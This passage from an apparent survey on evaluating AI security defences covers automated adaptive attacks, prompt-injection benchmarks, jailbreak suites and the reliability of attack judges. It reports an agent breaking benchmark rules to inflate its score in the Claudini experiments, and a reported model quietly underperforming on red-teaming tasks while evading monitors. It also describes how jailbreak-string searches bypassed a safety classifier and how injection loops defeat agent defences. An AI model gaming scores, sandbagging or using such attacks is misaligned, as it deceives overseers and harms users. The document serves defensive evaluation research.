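An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* recorded where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the 51 real defences. The model got 31 of them running in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. A single gradient step worked as an attack on 13, and a full search worked on 11. When a defence masked its gradient, the model never found the right remedy, and finding it takes more understanding than any other part of the job. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

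The 37% comes from 2025 models, and agents have become much better at long programming tasks since then. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some defences, such as training on attacked pictures, give real protection that may keep accuracy from falling below half.

In *Claudini* (March 2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues give coding agents 33 published algorithms for finding strings that make a language model produce a chosen output. An agent reads the earlier results, writes a new algorithm, runs it on a fixed amount of computation and studies the outcome, usually repeating this for about 100 rounds.

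In one experiment, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its attack algorithms on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests, the best published algorithm got past the screening 48% of the time, and the agent's best did so 80% of the time. A second, independent run reached 75% with a very different algorithm.

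In another experiment, agents practised on three unrelated models by forcing them to produce random sequences of tokens. The team then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and from Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues had given 56% for the best existing method. The agents' algorithms beat both figures, but the size of their lead depends heavily on how much work goes into the algorithms they are compared with.

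Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings, and the agents did much worse when they started with only one published algorithm. In one run, Claude also began to cheat after about 95 versions, using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. This improved its score on the practice request but not on the new ones, so an evaluator who uses an AI attacker must hide some test cases from it.

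Panfilov and colleagues argue that surviving such a system should be the minimum requirement for any new defence. That seems reasonable for models with public weights. But the method needs gradients and searches only for strings that force a particular output, so a defence could pass and still fail against an ordinary-looking email.

In other work, agents attack in plain language. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three injection defences, including MELON and Data Sentinel, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. Attack success rose by up to 50–60%. Tramèr's team did this kind of analysis themselves, by reading. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent repeatedly edits a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps a change only if it improves the score. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies similar automated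 research to agents already in commercial use.

These results overturn the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, at least for many defences, but they do not yet show that an agent can replace a skilled attacker. An AI attacker may also hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model quietly underperformed on these tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

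### Showing that the attacker tried hard enough

Developers who test their own defence have little reason to keep trying once an attack fails. Papers should therefore at least state what the attacker knew and how many attempts they had, so that readers can judge the effort. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows up to ten rounds of queries against each defence and lists the feedback the attacker receives. *RATION* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, gives the attacker the user's request, the available tools, a description of the defence and up to 200 runs per task.

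An adaptive attack should also do better than the static attack it replaces. In *RATION*, a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand to attack their own defence did worse than the standard static one, so its failure is no evidence of security. The two attacks that learned from feedback are more informative. *RATION* also acknowledges that it built no attacks specifically for the competing defences, which may make those defences look stronger than they are.

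*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports a similar result for its defence, Tool-Guard. Rewording the attacks to evade Tool-Guard left their success rate at zero, but it also lowered their success against the baseline, so the rewording had made the attacks weaker. Two general-purpose search methods did make the attacks more effective, and their success rate against Tool-Guard stayed very low, which is better evidence for the defence.

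Evaluations should also report attacks that failed. *APEX* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on its defence had a 0% success rate on two benchmarks. Its developers also tried an automated attacker called AutoDojo on a third, found that it barely improved on the original attacks, and left that setting out of their main adaptive results. They disclose this and give the fair reason that a weak attack is little evidence of how good a defence is. But *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the same attacker often exposed inflated claims across ten defences and five models, so readers would want to know why it added so little here.

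When more queries no longer help an attack, this shows only that one method has stopped improving, though it is a common argument for ending the test. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Human attackers still broke all 29 shared scenarios, including those where the search had failed.

Trying a variety of attacks may therefore matter more than persisting with one. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a prompt injection test that leaves out a whole technique can overstate robustness, however well it adapts the techniques it includes. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each break 60 of 100 pictures, each leaves 40% accuracy on its own, but together they could leave anything from 40% to zero.

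If a developer repairs a defence after an attack and then runs the same attack again, the result shows only that the repair works against that attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a model's test data, which developers must not use for tuning. Developers therefore need a new attack after each change to the defence. The simplest way to get one is to let outsiders attack the defence, and Nasr and colleagues ask developers to release their defences in a form that people can easily query.

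### What a failed attack is worth

Let p be the probability, before the test, that a defence has a weakness within its threat model, and let d be the probability that the attack would find such a weakness. If the attack fails, the probability that a weakness exists is:

P(weakness | failure) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Someone who has read the studies of thirteen, twelve and eight defences might start with p = 0.9, a 90% probability that the defence has a weakness. If a static attack that would find one weakness in ten (d = 0.1) fails, that probability falls only to 89%. For a good automated search, d might be roughly 0.69, because Nasr's program broke 69% of the scenarios that people broke. If that search fails, the probability falls to 74%. An attack would have to find about 99 weaknesses in 100 for its failure to bring the probability below 10%.

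Two runs of the same attack program tend to miss the same flaws, so repeating the test lowers the probability less than two independent attacks would. With d = 0.69, two independent attacks would lower it to 46%. An attack by a different team or with a different method is more informative than a repeat.

The formula also explains why identical results can deserve different amounts of trust. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under tests that broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests' success against two comparable systems gives some reason to think that d was not tiny, which a test that has never broken anything cannot give. But success against one model is only indirect evidence about d for another, because a stronger safeguard may have weaknesses that are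 harder to find.

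## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

An attack built for one defence shows whether that defence breaks, but it is less useful for comparing defences, because each one faces a different attack. A standard attack suite runs the same attacks with the same settings on every system. It also sets a minimum bar, since a defence that fails a public set of attacks is broken however well it did in its developers' own tests. Developers also don't have to write their own attacks, which is where many of the errors described earlier began.

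Standard suites conflict with adaptive testing because their attacks are fixed. Developers know the attacks in advance, and the attacks aren't adapted to the particular defence being tested. If developers try many versions of a defence and keep the one with the best score, they may be choosing the version that benefits most from gaps in the suite, even if nobody intends to cheat.

### How a shared platform can spread errors

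DEEPSEC, which Xiang Ling and colleagues presented at a leading security conference in 2019, put 16 attacks and 13 defences for image classifiers on one platform so that researchers could compare them uniformly. In a critique published the same year, Nicholas Carlini pointed out that DEEPSEC created its attacks against an undefended network and then tried the resulting images on the defended ones, so every defence faced the same weak attacks. He also found coding errors that made attacks and defences look less effective than they were.

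DEEPSEC then scored each defence by its average accuracy over the attacks. If 15 of 16 attacks never succeed and the last one always does, the average accuracy is 94%, but a real attacker would use the last attack every time and accuracy would be zero. Adding another 16 useless attacks would raise the average to 97%.

Mistakes like these do more damage in a platform than in a single paper because everyone who reuses the code repeats them, and the matching results can look like independent confirmation. The bug that Pintor's team found in four attack libraries, which made them discard images that had fooled the model, reached users in the same way. But public code also lets outsiders find such errors, and a single correction can reach every user.

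### AutoAttack

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a suite for image classifiers that has become the standard one. It counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, and the user doesn't have to choose step sizes or other settings. Each attack covers a different way in which a search can fail:

| Attack | How it searches | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
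| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient like PGD, but shortens its steps when progress stalls and returns to the best point so far | A badly chosen step size |
| Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio | Runs the same search with a different loss | Scores so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | Looks for the smallest change that moves the picture into another class | A loss that leads the search astray |
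| Square | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients | Masked gradients |

The second attack solves the problem in the worked case above, where multiplying a model's scores by 100 stopped PGD from moving. Its loss is:

L = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. This scaling doesn't change the loss for any picture, so it doesn't change the gradient either, and the search works as before.

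Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Many of those papers had used PGD, so much of the apparent progress had come from poorly tuned attacks.

AutoAttack still has only one attack that works without gradients, Square, and such attacks are usually weaker than those that use them. A defence that masks its gradients in a way that also hinders Square can pass the suite but fail against an attacker who has read its code.

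### What RobustBench admits

The RobustBench leaderboard deals with this weakness partly by restricting its entries. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, its output must not vary randomly, and it must not run an optimisation of its own while classifying a picture. These rules exclude many of the designs that AutoAttack handles badly. The organisers run AutoAttack on the eligible models and invite outsiders to submit stronger adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack warns that its result may be too high. The leaderboard therefore ranks only a limited class of defences.

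The top CIFAR-10 score has risen slowly, from 66.56% in 2021 to the roughly 74% that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. The data and computation used for training have grown much faster. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, the largest training runs now use 300 million different synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The randomised defence in the same work kept 76.6% accuracy, but this apparently higher score is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's figures. Its developers had to use a separate version of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 random draws, and they present the leaderboard's figures only as context. The defence would also be ineligible for RobustBench, which bans random outputs.

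### Testing the attacks

A suite's score is only an upper bound on robustness, so it helps to know how good the attacks are. AttackBench, by Antonio Cinà and colleagues, ranks attacks instead of defences. It compared more than 100 implementations and found that only a few did consistently well. Some had faults that stopped them from finding better solutions or from running at all.

AttackBench uses attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error. For each picture, it takes the smallest change that any attack in the collection found. Together these results form what the benchmark calls the attack frontier. Each attack then gets an optimality index that compares it with the frontier:

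index = (a·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a·ε₀ − area under the frontier's curve)

The curves show accuracy at each perturbation budget, a is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier has broken every picture. Take three pictures that a model classifies correctly, and two attacks that find these smallest changes, in units of 1/255:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Area up to 8 | Index |
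|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6.67 | 67% |
| Attack B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.67 | 67% |
| Better of the two | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 100% |

The area is the average of the smallest changes, with anything above 8 counted as 8. Attack A's index is therefore (8 − 6.67)/(8 − 6), or 67%. Neither attack is very good alone, but together they reach the frontier because they do well on different pictures.

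Scionis, Melis and colleagues used this index to build new suites in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). A program repeatedly gave more computing time to whichever attack improved the index most per extra query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They built the suites on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 pictures for each model. The new suites use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. AutoAttack's query count varies by model, because it stops attacking a picture once an attack succeeds. When the change to each pixel was limited, it used 192 queries for a model with no robustness and 6,691 for one of the most robust.

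The largest suite had a higher index than AutoAttack on most of the 13 models. But at the leaderboard's usual limit on how much each pixel can change, AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that AutoAttack's standard scores are close to the best that current gradient attacks can do on these models. It is weaker evidence about models with masked gradients, because every attack in the new collection needs gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their suites can't properly test such defences, so Square is still useful because it doesn't need gradients.

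Their more serious criticism concerns the single budget. When they recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at other budgets, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some movement is unavoidable, since the ranking at a tiny budget nearly matches the ranking by ordinary accuracy, and at a huge budget every model's accuracy is close to zero. When the budget limited the change to each pixel, only one pair of models changed places at budgets above the standard one.

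The type of limit matters much more. One CIFAR-10 model kept 66.7% accuracy when every pixel could change by up to 8/255, but only 7.8% when the limit applied to the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels. Another model kept 35.7% under the first limit and 51.7% under the second. The usual leaderboard uses the first limit and puts the first model far ahead, so anyone using it to choose a model needs to know which kind of change their attacker can make.

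### Suites for language models

A jailbreak suite has to standardise the requests, the length of the reply and the judge as well as the attacks, because all of them affect the result. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024 with 510 kinds of harmful request. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence worked well in every case. They also fixed the length of the models' replies, because this alone could change the measured success rate substantially. Results from papers that had used different lengths were therefore not comparable, even for the same attack on the same model.

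JailbreakBench, from Patrick Chao and colleagues in the same year, is smaller. It pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. It also publishes the jailbreak prompts that worked, so that other researchers can check the results.

MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard tests of AI hardware and software, released the first version of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. It reports how far a model's safety score falls under attack, which it calls the resilience gap. Across 39 text models, the score fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The gap is informative only alongside the scores. A model that falls from 60% safe replies to 50% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 80%, but it gives unsafe replies far more often under attack.

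Tests of agents also need a simulated workplace. AgentDojo, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, gives an agent tools for banking, messaging, travel and office work. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 test cases, each with an injection in something the agent reads. A program checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether the attacker's goal was met, so most cases don't need a human or a language model to judge them. The usual attack is a fixed text that presents the attacker's request as an important message.

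*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo's tasks favour some defences. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, so a defence can score well by making the agent stick to its first plan. The simulated pages and emails also contain few genuine instructions, so ignoring every instruction in them has little downside. Some of the attacks are also unrealistic. In one, the attacker's text is in the main body of an innocent person's own website, where an outsider normally couldn't put it.

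The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 longer tasks, and every one requires the agent to follow some useful instruction it finds along the way. For example, a bank may email a code that the agent has to enter before it can make a payment. With GPT-4o as the agent, several defences that had done well on AgentDojo made it nearly useless:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
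| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| DRIFT (checks actions against an initial plan) | 30% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 2% |
| Progent (restricts which tools the agent may use) | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's 0% attack success rate means little here because the agent also completed 0% of its tasks. That completion rate doesn't measure CaMeL's general usefulness, since Li and colleagues deliberately left out every task that an agent can plan in advance. AgentDojo consists almost entirely of such tasks. A company would need to know its own mix of tasks to predict how much CaMeL would reduce the share its agent completes.

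Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish tasks without asking the user for confirmation. The agents would otherwise have stopped too often to complete the tests, but the instruction removes a safeguard that some real products have.

### Building adaptation into the suite

A suite can keep the attacker's method fixed and let the attacks themselves vary. AutoDojo, from June 2026, does this with the tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Its attacker doesn't have the model's weights or know which defence is running, and learns only whether an injection worked. The attack has four steps:

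1. Try several known injections on the defended agent. Each one's score is the number of different user requests for which it works.
2. Show the best five attempts to a language model, which works out why they succeeded or failed and what kind of defence is probably present.
3. Have the model write a new injection, test it, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for six rounds in total, and return the best new injection.

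*AutoDojo* tested ten defences on five models. On GPT-4o-mini, the defences that had nearly stopped AgentDojo's fixed attack did noticeably worse:

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The increase depends on the model. PIGuard's figure rose only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so any defence would have looked effective.

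AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, mainly against weak defences, because it has to return a new injection even if a known one works better. An evaluator should therefore run both.

The tests also showed that an attack's success depends on the user's request. Some requests state the whole action, such as changing an address to one that the user gives. Others let the content the agent reads determine the action, such as asking it to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of the first kind and 54% of the second. An injection on a to-do list can be written as one more item, so it doesn't need to sound like an order. Changing the mix of requests in a suite would therefore change a filter's score, even if the filter and the attacks stayed the same.

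Defences that limit the agent's actions were much less sensitive to this. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (which checks where sensitive values came from) stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. ROPE and AutoDojo share several authors, so an outside test of ROPE would be stronger evidence.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark in which one language model attacks another over several rounds. They presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It has 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or reviewing a paper fairly. The attacker sees each reply and can then try something else, up to 15 times. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether:

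| Defending model | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract, also by Jain and colleagues, gives slightly higher figures for 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so allowing more attempts would probably have raised it further.

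An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed more often than an attacker with one, even if it learned nothing along the way. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra attempts, the researchers ran three scenarios with two attackers, each allowed up to 15 attempts. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the one that could not succeeded in none. This is strong evidence that learning from the replies made the difference in those scenarios.

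The near-zero success rate for first attempts is less informative, because the researchers revised the scenarios during design so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. A scenario in which the first attempt succeeds would be of little use for that purpose, so the difference between one round and 15 partly results from the design.

The defending model also began each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones, as if the attacker had opened a new chat. In another set of scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the model could remember earlier attempts. A benchmark that tests only with memory, or only without it, covers only one kind of product.

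Jain and colleagues then replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks. These worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on other models in only 12%. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A fixed suite of the attacks that worked on Gemini would therefore make GPT-5.4 look almost perfectly secure.

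A single score can also hide opposite weaknesses. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests for each model, attackers got the password 30 times from Opus and three times from Gemini. When the attacker forged a reviewer's change of score, Gemini accepted it 26 times and Opus never did. Their order on a leaderboard would depend on how many scenarios of each kind the organisers included.

### When adaptive attacks add little

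Some recent tests have found a much smaller effect. Li and colleagues wrote adaptive attacks for AgentDyn and tried them on three newer models without added defences:

| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 3.0% |

These figures could mean that the models are secure or that the attacks are weak. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation and say that research on attacks has fallen behind research on defences. They also suspect that developers trained the newer models on the best-known attack texts. Such training would explain the low rates for the fixed attacks but not for newly written ones.

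Other studies support them. The search by Nasr and colleagues, described earlier, succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, compared with 2.1% here. The tasks were different, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Nasr's program could also make hundreds of attempts at each scenario, while Li's team wrote its attacks by hand for each type of task. Jain and colleagues broke models in 8% to 17% of contests, and two of those models are newer than any in the table.

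*APEX* shows that adaptation can add a lot, even though attack success against its own defence stayed at 0% in all three of its main adaptive tests. Adapting the same attacks raised success by 22 to 45 percentage points against undefended agents and by 2 to 27 points against other defences. AutoDojo, for example, raised success from 41% to 86% against an undefended agent and from 11% to 26% against CaMeL.

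Since these attacks clearly work, their failure against the APEX defence is more informative than the failures on AgentDyn. Before the agent reads any outside content, the defence works out which actions the user has authorised and where each value may come from, and it then blocks everything else. This gives a reason to expect the attacks to fail, since rewording an injection doesn't change what the user authorised.

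The result is weaker because APEX's developers ran the tests themselves and used general attack methods, which are hard to refine against a defence that never fails. If every injection scores zero, the scores don't show which one came closest to succeeding, so AutoDojo has no promising attempt to improve. An attacker who knew how the defence derives its list of authorised actions could instead look for mistakes in that list.

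The guarantee also has limits that a benchmark may not test. If a user asks for a reply to an email and the attacker influences only the wording of the reply, the action is authorised and the harm falls outside the threat model. The defence also cannot fully handle a request to carry out whatever tasks an email contains, the kind of request on which AutoDojo did best against filters.

### Recommendations from Dagstuhl

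In November 2025, a working group at another Dagstuhl seminar discussed how to improve these benchmarks. Its report appears in the seminar's proceedings, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* (Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues). The group wanted suites to keep the software around a test fixed but change the test's content, so that companies can't train their models on the answers. It also recommended publishing new benchmarks continually and running several adaptive versions of each attack, because language models respond differently from one run to the next.

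All this is expensive. In an informal check, the group found that many items in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together, so it proposed saving money by replacing most of them with a small representative set. Evaluators could then afford stronger attacks on each item. However, a small set is easier to train on, so its content would need to change even more often.

The group also acknowledged that adaptive attacks make defences hard to compare, because each attack is specific to one defence and one environment. If one attack beats defence A 30% of the time and a different attack beats defence B 50% of the time, A may be stronger or may have faced a weaker attack. The group's practical answer is a shared test program that researchers can plug any attack and any defence into.

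Such a program would let evaluators test every defence against the same set of adaptive attackers with the same budget. AutoDojo does this with one attacker, which is not enough for a reliable ranking. When *AutoDojo* compared its method with four earlier ones, allowing each the same number of attempts, its method was the strongest against most defences but not against DRIFT. A ranking based on AutoDojo alone would therefore make DRIFT look more secure than it is.

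The shared budget also needs a unit. Günnemann and colleagues report that the group favoured measuring attacks by money, time and how noticeable they are, but warned against using such limits to rule out strong attacks artificially. A later section covers FAR.AI's standard, which addresses cost.

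## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Running the same attacks on every defence allows a fair comparison only if the evaluator can tell which attacks worked. For an image classifier, the evaluator only has to compare two labels. For a chatbot, the evaluator has to decide whether the model really refused, whether it answered the attacker's question or a different one, and whether the answer would help anyone do harm. An agent can also carry out only part of an attack, for example by sending the data the attacker wanted to the wrong address.

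### Kinds of judge

The judge can be a keyword rule, a language model, a person, or a program that checks what an agent did. Each kind has typical errors:

| Judge | What counts as a success | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | A reply without a stock refusal phrase | A reply that only translates the request | Full instructions that follow "I'm sorry, but" |
| Language model | A reply that it rates as harmful | A refusal that quotes the attack | Harmful instructions told as a story |
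| Person | A reply that breaks a written standard | Convincing instructions that would not work | A technical answer whose danger only an expert would see |
| Check of actions | A forbidden change to an account or file | A tool call that a later safeguard would block | Harm that appears in a later session |

An attack can rank first under one judge and last under another. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One method translated each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword rule, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3-30B, a language model given written scoring instructions. It ranked first under the first two judges and last under Qwen3-30B. Of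 50 replies from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English, and the keyword rule counted these as successes.

Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B against human labels for this task, so the 2.7% may be wrong too. Qwen3-30B also wasn't always the strictest judge. A method that hides requests in layers of science fiction scored 37.3% under Qwen3-30B and zero under the classifier.

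Checking an agent's actions, as AgentDojo does, requires less interpretation, but the evaluator still has to decide when to check. An attacker can plant text in an agent's long-term memory that redirects the agent weeks later, and an evaluator who checks at the end of the first session would record the attack as a failure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* found no benchmark that tests for these delayed attacks.

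### Answers that comply but don't help

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made the first systematic case that counting useless answers as successes inflates success rates. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and showed part of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly's team tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent, and the full replies contained nothing anyone could act on.

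Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the reply refuses, and how specific and convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. It rescales the last two answers to run from 0 to 1, then computes:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A vague reply that gets 2 out of 5 on both scales scores 0.25. A keyword rule would count it as a complete success.

The team compared several judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies, using the median of five people's ratings for each reply. The first column of figures below is the judge's average score minus the human average, with both scored from 0 to 1. The second is how closely the judge's ranking of jailbreak methods used on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (perfect match).

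| Judge | Average bias | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The keyword rule exaggerated success and also tended to rank worse jailbreaks higher. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks that overcome refusals also make models less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions.

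*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaking made answers up to 91% less useful, and that more capable models were not affected less. The second finding may no longer hold, since *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI, July 2026) cites *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) as evidence that the loss disappears as models improve. Evaluators therefore have to check the quality of a jailbroken answer rather than assume it is poor.

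### How well model judges agree with people

A judge can agree with a better one most of the time and still be useless for detecting successful attacks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. On replies from Gemma 3 12B, the small model Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.0% of the time, but it never chose "compliance", which the reference judge chose 128 times. The reference judge labelled 71.6% of the replies as refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it nearly as often.

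Llama labelled 96 of those 128 replies as evasions, probably because many of the attacks presented harmful instructions as fiction or history. Counting how often a judge uses each label reveals this kind of failure without human labelling. The reference judge also seems to have missed some successful attacks. In two small samples, people found compliance in 27.1% and 28.2% of replies, while the reference judge found it in 16.5% and 14.9%.

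*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compared four safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier, which had done well in the StrongREJECT comparison, was right only 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain harmful requests.

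Part of this gap arises because people labelled only the replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The two studies also used different standards, since the newer one counted instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work. The result is therefore weak evidence of a judge's overall accuracy, but it does show that a flagged reply needs checking before anyone counts it as a successful attack.

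Adding judges may not help. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on the same replies, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

### A well-documented check

Human labels are the usual standard, although Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Timm and colleagues use such labels well to validate their judge. The judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contains. An attack succeeds only if all three scores reach a threshold.

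Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies using written rules, and a second person independently labelled a fifth of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80. The team then relabelled all 84 replies on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without showing reviewers either verdict. In the final comparison:

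- the judge agreed with people on 89.0% of replies;
- it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures;
- it missed 23.6% of successes, ranging from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology.

Publishing both error rates lets readers work out which way the results are biased. With a miss rate of 23.6%, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%. The report calls a jailbreak "universal" only if it scores at least 75%, so it probably undercounts universal jailbreaks.

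The labellers who checked the judge were not experts in the subjects. They relabelled only the replies on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so errors the two shared went unnoticed. For two of the four models, the team chose roughly equal numbers of replies the judge had flagged and replies it had not. People found 58 successful attacks among these models' 206 unflagged replies. If the judge left a much larger share of replies unflagged in the full test, its miss rate there could be well above 23.6%.

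### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose 200 of 10,000 attacks succeed (2%), and a judge misses 10% of successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures. It flags 180 of the 200 successes and 294 of the 9,800 failures, so it reports 474 successes, a success rate of about 4.7%. Most of these are false alarms, even though the judge was right about 96.9% of the attacks.

Let θ be the true success rate, r the reported rate, a the share of failures that the judge flags, and b the share of successes that it misses. Then:

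r = (1 − b)θ + a(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that researchers first developed for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, (0.0474 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.10) = 0.02, the true rate.

The evaluator has to estimate a and b from replies that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty in those estimates. If the judge scores n attacks and people label m₀ failures and m₁ successes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

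[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ²b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

With 300 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the margin of error in the example is about 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate a, so running more attacks would hardly help. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,900 labelled failures.

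The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is little better than chance. A judge that guesses at random has a + b = 1, so the formula divides by zero. Choosing which replies to label based on the judge's verdicts, as Timm's team partly did, also distorts the estimates of a and b unless the evaluator reweights the sample.

Reusing error rates from another attack or model causes a less obvious problem. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of successes changes, as long as a and b stay the same. But suppose a second attack also succeeds 2% of the time and produces garbled replies, 8% of which the judge wrongly flags. The judge reports 9.6%, and correcting with the first attack's 3% rate gives 7.6%, which makes the second attack look almost four times as effective as the first.

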